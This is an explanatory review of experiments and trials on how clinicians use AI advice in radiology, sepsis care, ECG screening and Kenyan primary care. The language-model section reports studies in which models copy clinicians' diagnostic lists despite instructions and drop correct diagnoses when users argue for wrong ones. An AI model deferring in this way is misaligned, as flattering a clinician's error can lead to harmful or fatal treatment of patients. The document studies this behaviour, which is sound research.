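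Test sets also contain far more disease than readers see in ordinary work. Two-thirds of the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer, whereas a screening reader sees mostly healthy women. Readers who expect cancer may search harder and call more images suspicious. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examines this effect alongside that of AI in an experiment with equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases.

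Short experiments also miss changes over time. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether their radiologists got better at using CheXpert, because they had randomised the order of the conditions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports on a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists there rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year.

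Finally, errors in a reader study don't affect patients, so the study can't show whether an extra five points of absolute error would change anyone's treatment. In a hospital, a false alarm may lead to a biopsy, or the treating doctor may recognise it and do nothing. A missed finding may delay treatment, or a colleague may catch it the next morning.

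## Experiments with written cases and simulated wards

Radiologists in reader studies only have to decide what an image shows, but most clinicians also have to decide what to do about it, and more than one treatment is often defensible. Researchers study these decisions with vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient that clinicians read before giving a diagnosis or treatment plan. Some researchers instead build a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a colleague playing the nurse. Either way, every clinician gets the same patient, so differences between patients cannot explain differences between clinicians. These decisions are harder to score than radiology readings because a biopsy cannot later confirm, for example, the right dose of fluid, so researchers usually have to rely on expert opinion.

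### Six difficult sepsis cases

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure to a dangerous level. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that recommends one of twelve treatments, each combining one of four fluid options with one of three vasopressor options. The system searches past hospital records for the 100 situations most like the patient's, groups them by the treatment that doctors gave, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

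The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training. They estimated that following its recommendations would have led to better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. For some kinds of complicated patient, such as those with abnormal results in several organ systems, the estimates instead favoured the doctors' decisions, although chance could explain the difference.

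The researchers then wrote up six complicated cases from real patients and gave them to 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. For each case, each physician chose one of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours. Five intensive-care specialists, who never saw the AI's advice, had already rated every option on a seven-point scale from most likely harmful to most likely helpful. A treatment counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case, and each case had between one and four optimal treatments.

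Every physician handled one randomly chosen case without AI, which produced 225 unaided decisions, or about 37 per case. The decisions for each case included an average of 7.7 different treatments. Some of this variation was probably harmless, since the specialists thought at least three treatments in each case were likely to help. But only 47.1% of the unaided decisions were optimal.

For their other cases, the physicians saw the AI's advice in one of three formats, which the researchers assigned at random.

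| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format led to decisions that differed significantly in quality from unaided ones, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). The only significant difference between formats was that the single recommendation led to better decisions than the options to avoid. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the AI helped anyone. More surprisingly, physicians who received a single recommendation, often a poor one, did far better than they would have by following it (56.3% versus 31.8%).

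The percentages in the table are averages over physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues measured spread mainly by counting the different treatments physicians chose, but they did this only for unaided decisions, so the count cannot show whether the advice brought physicians closer together. Simply repeating the count in the advised groups could also mislead, because a larger group of physicians will tend to choose a greater number of treatments even if its members are no more divided.

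### Adapting advice instead of accepting or rejecting it

Physicians can accept part of a recommendation. For example, an AI might recommend up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, and the physician might give the fluid but also start one vasopressor. Her plan matches the recommendation on fluid and differs by one step on vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues call this an adjacent plan, and they counted such plans separately from exact matches and from all other plans.

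Without advice, 8.0% of decisions matched the plan that the AI would have recommended, and 33.3% were adjacent to it. With the single recommendation on screen, exact matches rose to 26.8%, while adjacent plans stayed level at 33.2% because two opposite changes cancelled out. Adjacent plans fell from 48.7% of decisions to 21.3% when the advice was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two changes was, which suggests that physicians could tell to some extent when a recommendation needed altering.

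The physicians could not always tell when the advice was poor. The shift towards matching it exactly was not significantly smaller in those cases, so some physicians were over-relying on it.

A hospital that recorded only acceptance and rejection would classify 73% of these decisions as rejections. Its managers might conclude that physicians were mostly ignoring the AI, and miss that plans with little resemblance to the recommendation had fallen from 59% of decisions to 40%. Treating every adjacent plan as an adaptation would also be a mistake, because a third of unaided decisions were adjacent to advice the physicians had never seen. To identify adaptation, researchers need to know what physicians would have done without the output, either from a comparison group or from a plan each physician records before seeing it.

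Adaptation improved decisions in this experiment because the AI's poor recommendations were usually close to a good one. In the cases with poor advice, the odds of being optimal were 48 times as high for plans adjacent to the AI's recommendation as for plans further away (confidence interval 14 to 173). If the AI had been badly wrong, a plan one step from its recommendation would probably have been wrong too. The analysis also divides only six cases into those with good and poor advice, so peculiarities of one or two patients could have strongly influenced the result.

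Physicians were less discerning with the other two formats. Those who saw several options to consider chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, and showed no sign of separating good lists from poor ones. Those who saw options to avoid stayed away from good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed, choosing them 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%. One physician wrote: "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that a single recommendation takes less effort to read, leaving more attention for the patient. The comments offer only weak support for this explanation. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had received the single recommendation.

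### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a simulation suite at Imperial College London to recreate some of the demands that online cases leave out, such as walking up to a patient and answering a nurse. Each of the 38 intensive-care doctors reviewed six patients with sepsis. The room contained a mannequin that the doctors could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse, who was a member of the research team and followed a fixed script.

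For each patient, the doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of the vasopressor noradrenaline, then saw the AI's recommended doses and prescribed again. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. That question separates advice a doctor merely disagrees with from advice she considers dangerous. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system. One unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor dose for a woman whose infected heart valves were leaking.

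The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract reports a higher rejection rate for unsafe advice, 92%, because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. The doctors did not stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and they did not ask for a senior opinion on about six of those.

Senior help mattered most for junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care. They requested a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. With these requests included, juniors stopped or referred 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, which is not a significant difference. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one.

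The 92% figure assumes that a senior doctor would have come and rejected the advice, but none came during the experiment. Senior doctors in the experiment stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves. If the senior doctors who were called had done equally well, the total would be just over 90%. The total would be lower on a real ward at night if the senior doctor were busy with another patient, so the same junior doctor could be safer in one hospital than in another.

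Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe recommendations. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the recommended treatment. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe treatment go ahead.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. After an unsafe recommendation they fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 960 times, compared with 700 after a safe one. They did not look more at the patient, the monitor or the chart, or at the explanations shown with the advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors were not trying to work out why the AI had gone wrong. But the doctors had assessed the patient a few minutes earlier and may have remembered enough to recognise a dangerous dose without checking the chart again,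 a possibility the gaze data cannot rule out.

The unsafe doses were also extreme, so they were easier to recognise than many real errors would be. Other doctors who piloted the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that defining unsafe doses so conservatively may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. The doctors in the study also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting.

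Most of these results are averages, but Festor and colleagues also plotted the doses that each doctor chose before seeing the AI's advice, and found wide differences between doctors who had identical information. Doctors whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice. Each doctor saw only two unsafe recommendations, which is too few to rank individuals, because a doctor who missed one of the two might usually catch nine in ten.

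### Why the same advice can widen differences

Stopping an unsafe recommendation does not necessarily free a doctor from its influence. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

w = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A doctor who first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 has moved a quarter of the way, so w = 0.25. The value of w did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A doctor might therefore refuse to let a machine give the unsafe dose and still move her own prescription towards it. In the sepsis vignettes, following the AI's advice in part often led to a better plan, but moving partway towards a dangerous dose could harm the patient. Reassuringly, the doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe doses also tended to ask for a second opinion.

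Doctors also differ in how much they change their prescriptions in response to advice, and this affects how much prescriptions vary between doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier paper from the same London group, measured that variation directly. Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written sepsis cases each. Some cases came with no advice, and others came with what other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation. The AI recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a real system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

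The AI recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with doctors who received no advice, and adding an explanation did not increase the shift. Doctors' years of experience and attitude to AI explained little of the variation in how closely they followed the recommendation. Doses varied more between doctors when the recommendation was high and less when it was low.

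A little algebra shows how advice can have both effects. Let x be the dose a doctor would give without advice, μ the average of these doses, A the recommended dose and w the fraction of the distance that the doctor moves. If w has no connection with x, then

Var(final dose) = E[(1 − w)²]·Var(x) + Var(w)·(A − μ)²,

where Var is again the variance and E is an average over doctors. The first term shrinks as doctors move towards the same recommendation. The second comes from their disagreement about how far to move, and it grows with the square of the distance between the recommendation and the usual dose.

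Suppose unaided doctors give an average of 100 ml an hour, with a standard deviation of 50. In one hypothetical hospital, every doctor moves halfway to the recommended dose. In another, half the doctors adopt the recommended dose and half ignore it.

| Recommended dose | Average final dose in both hospitals | Standard deviation if everyone moves halfway | Standard deviation if half follow and half ignore |
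|---|---|---|---|
| 120 ml an hour | 110 ml | 25 ml | 37 ml |
| 250 ml an hour | 175 ml | 25 ml | 83 ml |

Each recommendation produces the same average dose in both hospitals, so a study that reported only the average shift would show no difference between them. But at the second hospital, doctors' doses vary much more with the higher recommendation than they did without AI. In this example, a recommendation more than about 71 ml from the usual dose increases the variation at that hospital.

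The formula treats high and low recommendations alike, so it cannot by itself explain why only the high ones widened the spread in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that a dose cannot go below zero, which limits how far a low recommendation can be from the usual dose. Doctors may also agree more readily about giving less of a drug than about giving more. The experiment did not test either explanation.

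### Language models and wrong diagnoses

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, add another source of variation because each clinician decides what to ask. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases using either GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or the usual sources alone. The trial ran at the end of 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they named the three most likely diagnoses, listed the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group the physicians were in scored the whole answer.

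Physicians' median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. When one of the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 with a carefully prepared prompt, the model alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt may explain part of the gap, since the physicians wrote their own prompts.

The trial compared physicians who used GPT-4 with physicians who did not, and it did not measure how much any individual gained from the model. The middle half of the scores ran from 66% to 87% with GPT-4 and from 63% to 84% without it, a range of 21 percentage points in each group. Each score is for a single case, so these ranges reflect differences in case difficulty as well as differences between physicians. The equal ranges therefore do not show that GPT-4 left the variation between physicians unchanged.

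Because GPT-4 did so well alone, the trial provided little evidence about what physicians do when a language model is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI outputs critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

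Physicians with the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all the cases, including three in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it measured how much the errors lowered scores, but not whether physicians would have done better without AI.

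The standard deviations that Qazi and colleagues report hint at uneven responses, since scores had a standard deviation of 19.7 points with unchanged advice and 30.5 with altered advice. Some increase was inevitable, because the second group received good advice on some cases and bad advice on others. But if the errors had lowered every score on the three affected cases by the same amount, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 23. The rest of the increase suggests that wrong advice badly misled some physicians on some cases and barely affected others. It is impossible to tell from the group figures whether certain physicians were more easily misled or certain errors were more convincing.

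When a language model drafts a reply to a patient's message, clinicians can send the text unchanged, so any error they miss reaches the patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Researchers commonly measured the editing by message length and edit distance (the amount of text the clinician changed).

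Neither measure shows whether the message is safe to send. One clinician may shorten a draft and warm up its greeting but leave a wrong dose in place, while another corrects only the dose. The first clinician would appear more careful because her edit distance is larger. Biro and colleagues examined safety in 2025 by looking at the errors left in AI-drafted messages to patients. To compare clinicians on this, researchers have to give them the same flawed drafts and record which errors each of them catches.

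### Different clinicians, different outputs

In all the imaging and sepsis experiments so far, the AI's assessment of a case was the same whoever was reading it. A language model may give two clinicians different outputs about the same patient, because it also responds to what each has written. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how strongly a clinician's opinion influences the model's answer.

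Researchers tested eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran some models at several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version received the case first alone, then with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to analyse the case independently and not mimic the clinician. One list came from the experts in the published case. The other was misleading, because the researchers had removed the correct diagnosis and substituted next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. They ran every combination 20 times.

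The models followed the clinician despite the instruction. With the case alone, 65.8% of answers shared at least three diagnoses with the expert list, compared with 93.5% when the model was also given the list. The correct diagnosis appeared an average of 20.4 percentage points more often after the expert list, but some of that increase was copying, which gives the expert no new information. After the misleading list, the correct diagnosis appeared an average of 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

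Lopez and colleagues also used lists from real clinicians. In an earlier study, 28 clinicians had worked on six cases from the trial by Goh and colleagues, producing 92 lists, with between 12 and 23 per case. In 25 of these lists, the clinician had left out both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. When the researchers gave the lists to GPT-4o, its answers again moved towards the clinician's. In the main comparison, which excluded those 25 lists, the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

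Lopez and colleagues compared models' answers with and without a clinician's list, and reported averages for each model. They did not directly compare the answers that two clinicians would receive for the same patient. But clinicians wrote different lists for the same case, and the models' answers moved towards whichever list was provided, so it is reasonable to infer that two clinicians would have received different answers. The order of assessment would matter, because a model that assesses the case before receiving the clinician's list cannot copy it.

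This changes the accuracy formula in the opening section, where q, the share of cases in which the AI is right, was the same for every clinician at a site. With a language model, q can differ between clinicians, and it may be lowest for those who need help most. GPT-5 without extended reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when it had only the case, and in 65.1% when it was also given a misleading list. So a clinician who has missed the diagnosis is less likely to see it in the reply if she tells the model what she thinks.

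Two clinicians who enter the same text could receive different advice, even about a step that might kill the patient. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians rate how much harm each misleading next step could do. On average across the 21 versions, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one of the 20 runs, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half of them.

Outputs can diverge further when a clinician argues with the model. In a second experiment, the researchers waited until a model had chosen the correct diagnosis and then argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o gave up the correct diagnosis 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so in 5.6% to 7.3% of runs, but when they were wrong, they accepted the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

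How the clinician argued for a wrong diagnosis also mattered, but the effect ran in opposite directions in different models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician asserted it without reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis more often after a bare assertion (73.9% of runs) than when given reasons (42.9%). A doctor who explains her reasoning and one who types only a diagnosis could therefore get different answers about the same patient, and which doctor gets the safer answer would depend on the model their hospital uses.

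## Trials in working clinics

A clinician who agrees with an AI output that calls for a test still has to order it, persuade the patient to have it and act on the result. Trials in working clinics cover these steps, so they can measure whether AI changes what happens to patients. They are worse at measuring how much individual clinicians differ, largely because of how researchers have to assign the AI.

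### Why researchers randomise clinicians

In most drug trials, researchers assign each patient to a treatment at random. This can go wrong in trials of AI advice, because a clinician who has read the AI's suggestions for one patient may remember them when treating the next. If the next patient is in the comparison group, that patient benefits from the AI too, and the trial underestimates its effect. Researchers therefore often run cluster-randomised trials, in which they randomise clinicians or whole care teams and put all of a clinician's patients in the same group.

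Such a trial needs more patients, because patients who share a clinician also share her habits. The number needed grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. The researchers who planned the 2025 trial in Kenya described below expected about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. That implies a ρ of only about 0.006, yet it means that 9,000 patients provide no more information than 6,000 unrelated ones.

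The design also prevents researchers from measuring the AI's effect on any one clinician, because each clinician works either with the AI or without it. Researchers can compare clinicians in the AI group who often followed it with those who rarely did, but that comparison is not randomised, because the clinicians chose how much to use the AI. The reasons for their choices, such as having sicker patients or a long-standing habit of ordering tests, may affect the results even if the AI has no effect.

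### An AI reading of electrocardiograms

A trial at Mayo Clinic, a US health system, illustrates both kinds of comparison. The AI screened for low ejection fraction, which means that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The condition is treatable but often causes no symptoms at first. Doctors normally diagnose it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Mayo's algorithm used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick and common recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate whether a patient was likely to have it.

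According to Mayo Clinic's news release *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool*, the trial involved 358 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at 48 primary care practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The researchers randomised care teams. The AI read the ECGs of 22,641 patients between August 2019 and March 2020, but only clinicians in the intervention group could see the results. When a result was positive, they received an email and a report that recommended considering an echocardiogram.

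*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this trial and eight other studies of AI in live use. In the trial, clinicians newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the intervention group and 1.6% in the comparison group. Among patients with a positive AI result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Clinicians who saw the results ordered more echocardiograms for those patients, although the total number did not rise.

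These comparisons are randomised, but Taj and colleagues had some concerns about bias. Clinicians knew which group they were in when they decided whether a patient needed an ECG, so the two groups could have ended up with different kinds of patients. The AI gave a positive result for 6.0% of patients in both groups, which is reassuring.

### High and low adopters

In *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022) then studied 165 clinicians in the intervention group and their 11,573 patients. They defined adoption as ordering an echocardiogram after the alert. High adopters did so at least 64.3% of the time, according to the trade publication Cardiovascular Business. Forty-one clinicians, about a quarter, were high adopters, and the other 124 were low adopters.

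High adopters diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their patients with a positive result, compared with 16.9% for low adopters. This gap of 17 percentage points is more than three times the five-point difference between the randomised groups, but much of it may not be due to the AI.

One reason is that adoption is defined by ordering echocardiograms, the test that detects the condition, which almost guarantees a difference in diagnoses. Suppose that 40% of patients with a positive result have low ejection fraction, and that two clinicians choose whom to test without regard to who has it. A clinician who tests 80% of these patients will diagnose 32% of them, and one who tests 40% will diagnose 16%. These figures are close to what Rushlow and colleagues found, and the difference would appear even if both clinicians ordered the tests out of habit and never read the emails.

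Clinicians probably ordered many of the tests out of habit or because of something else in the patient's record. In the comparison group, where nobody saw the AI's results, clinicians still diagnosed 14.5% of the patients whom the AI had marked as positive, about three-quarters of the rate in the intervention group. Some clinicians in the comparison group must also have ordered more echocardiograms than others. A fair analysis would compare the high adopters with the clinicians in the comparison group who would have become high adopters, but nobody can identify those clinicians.

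Chance also affected which clinicians counted as high adopters. If 6% of the 11,573 patients had a positive result, about 700 did, or roughly four per clinician. A clinician with four alerts had to order three echocardiograms to pass the threshold. One who orders them for half of such patients in the long run would pass by luck nearly a third of the time. Because the same few patients determined both a clinician's adoption and her diagnoses, a lucky run would raise both. Split sampling solved this problem in the X-ray experiment.

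Differences between patients may also explain part of the gap. High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, worked more often in family medicine than in internal medicine, and tended to have less complex patients. Age, gender, years of experience and number of patients did not predict adoption. The published odds ratio for diagnosis was 1.62 (confidence interval 1.21 to 2.17), but the raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.5, so the researchers presumably adjusted for some of these differences.

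The news release describes the high adopters as less experienced with complex patients, which is different from having fewer complex patients. If they lacked experience, the hospital might want to train them or ask why experienced colleagues trusted the AI less. But if their patients were healthier, a low adopter may have had good reasons not to order the test.

*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, 2022) reports some of those reasons from interviews and focus groups with 29 clinicians. The clinicians came from the five care teams that had followed the AI's recommendation most often and the five that had followed it least. Some patients were already known to have heart disease, and one had end-stage liver failure. Clinicians also worried about the cost of an echocardiogram, which one put at several thousand dollars.

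Other reasons had nothing to do with the patient's health. The email usually arrived after the patient had gone home, so acting on it could mean an extra half-hour phone call. It always went to the primary care clinician, even when the emergency department had ordered the ECG, and the recipient could not tell who was supposed to follow up. A clinician who did not order an echocardiogram might therefore have had good reason to override the AI, lacked time, or believed a colleague was dealing with it.

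The interviewers did not know which teams had high adherence, and found no prominent differences in the themes the two kinds of team raised. This is evidence against a simple division between clinicians who trusted AI and those who did not. But the interviews took place after the clinicians had finished using the tool, and 29 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in attitude.

### A similar alert in hospital

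Taj and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial at a teaching hospital in Taiwan, where a similar AI warned doctors of a probable ejection fraction of 50% or less. The trial included 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, a relative increase similar to Mayo's, but the doctors seem to have achieved it differently. They consulted a cardiologist for 29.3% of the patients the AI rated as high-risk, compared with 23.5% in the comparison group. They did not order more echocardiograms overall, but a larger share showed the condition (34.2% versus 20.2%).

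The setting is a likely explanation. A doctor can ask a cardiologist to see a patient who is still in the hospital, whereas Mayo's primary care clinicians had to call patients at home about a test. If the Taiwanese researchers had measured adoption by echocardiograms ordered, as Mayo did, they might have concluded that doctors were ignoring the alert.

This trial is weaker evidence than Mayo's. Taj and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias because the researchers changed the main outcome and the follow-up period and updated the trial's public registration after data collection ended. The explanation about cardiologists also comes from an unplanned analysis. Deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups.

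In another Taiwanese trial, from 2024, deaths did fall. The AI used the ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying and sent a warning to the responsible physician. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group had died. Most of the difference was among patients whose ECG the AI had classed as high-risk. Taj and colleagues rated this trial at low risk of bias. The trial's researchers randomised 15,965 individual patients among only 39 physicians, so each physician treated patients with and without the warning. Warnings could have made physicians more vigilant with everyone, which would have hidden part of the benefit. But in principle, researchers can also use this design to estimate how much the AI changed each physician's care, which was not possible in the Mayo trial.

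### Penda Health's first version

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and diagnose and prescribe without a physician. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinicians could press a button to have a language model from OpenAI comment on their notes.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption as the share of visits in which a clinician used the button. This share rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. In interviews, some clinicians said they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. The researchers saw a weakness in this approach, because clinicians who wrongly believe they understand a case will not ask for help with it.

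Clinics took up the tool at very different rates. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that use across the 16 clinics ranged from 29% to 54% of consultations in July 2024. By September, average use had risen and the gap between clinics had widened. The tool was used in 81% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 41% at another.

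The same researchers had physicians review 1,469 records in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. In 62% of them, the clinician had changed nothing in response. The physicians considered the advice actively harmful in 115 cases, and clinicians had fully or partly adopted it in 67 of those, although follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result. The advice had reduced a risk in the clinician's own first notes in 118 cases, but clinicians had also ignored much useful advice.

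### Redesign, coaching and unresolved red alerts

Penda's second version of the tool, from January 2025, checked the notes automatically whenever a clinician finished a section, so clinicians no longer had to ask. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians could choose whether to open the yellow bell. They had to acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, but could still keep their decision.

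*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the launch of this version at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda called it a quality-improvement project, but it randomly assigned clinicians within each clinic, 57 with the tool and 49 without. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the results.

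The main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", in which the AI's last check of at least one section of the notes was red. The AI also checked the comparison group's notes without displaying anything, so the researchers could count the red alerts those clinicians would have seen. At the start, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more problems than those who could not.

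As with sepsis alerts, Penda's staff could not tell from the rate alone whether clinicians had missed the alerts or overridden them, so they visited every clinic and watched the tool in use. Responses arrived late because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, when it was too late to change a prescription, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

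From March, Penda also had respected colleagues at each clinic explain the tool and give weekly coaching. Penda told each clinician in the AI group her left-in-red rate and how it ranked against her peers, which surprised many of them. The AI group's rate fell to about 20%, while the comparison group's stayed near 40%. Because the faster software and the coaching reached the same clinicians at nearly the same time, the study cannot separate their effects.

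The improvement was uneven. Among clinicians with the tool, the rate at the 10th percentile (those who left the fewest visits in red) fell from 20% to zero, and the rates at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles also fell considerably. At the 90th percentile, the rate rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. The clinicians at the 90th percentile may have changed from week to week, but the pattern suggests that coaching helped most clinicians and did not help a minority.

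A lower left-in-red rate is valuable only if red alerts identify real problems. To check this, 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

Red indicated a higher risk of error, but the physicians judged that a third of treatments that ended in green still contained an error and that about a third of those left in red did not. For decisions about tests, the error rate did not differ significantly between the colours. The physicians agreed only modestly with each other about what counted as an error. A clinician could therefore have been right to leave an alert red, and could still have made an error after working until the screen turned green.

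During the coaching period, diagnostic errors were 16% less frequent in the AI group and treatment errors were 13% less frequent. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The share of the AI group's visits that started with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts, which would lower the rate without necessarily changing the care.

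### The deaths in the 2025 study

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the comparison group. Each group had one death. The patient who died in the comparison group was a young adult who had come in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The AI had produced several red alerts that called for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

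The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI had produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

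The paper describes both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of the tool, and reports that clinicians ignored critical alerts in some cases. It does not establish that anyone ignored an alert in the infant's case. The missing record matters because an alert that failed to appear would call for a software repair, while one that a clinician dismissed would call for a different response. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. One death in each group is too few to show whether the tool saved lives.

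### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began at Penda four days after the quality-improvement study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each possible failure.

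Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result shows a clear effect, but oddly, they point in opposite directions.

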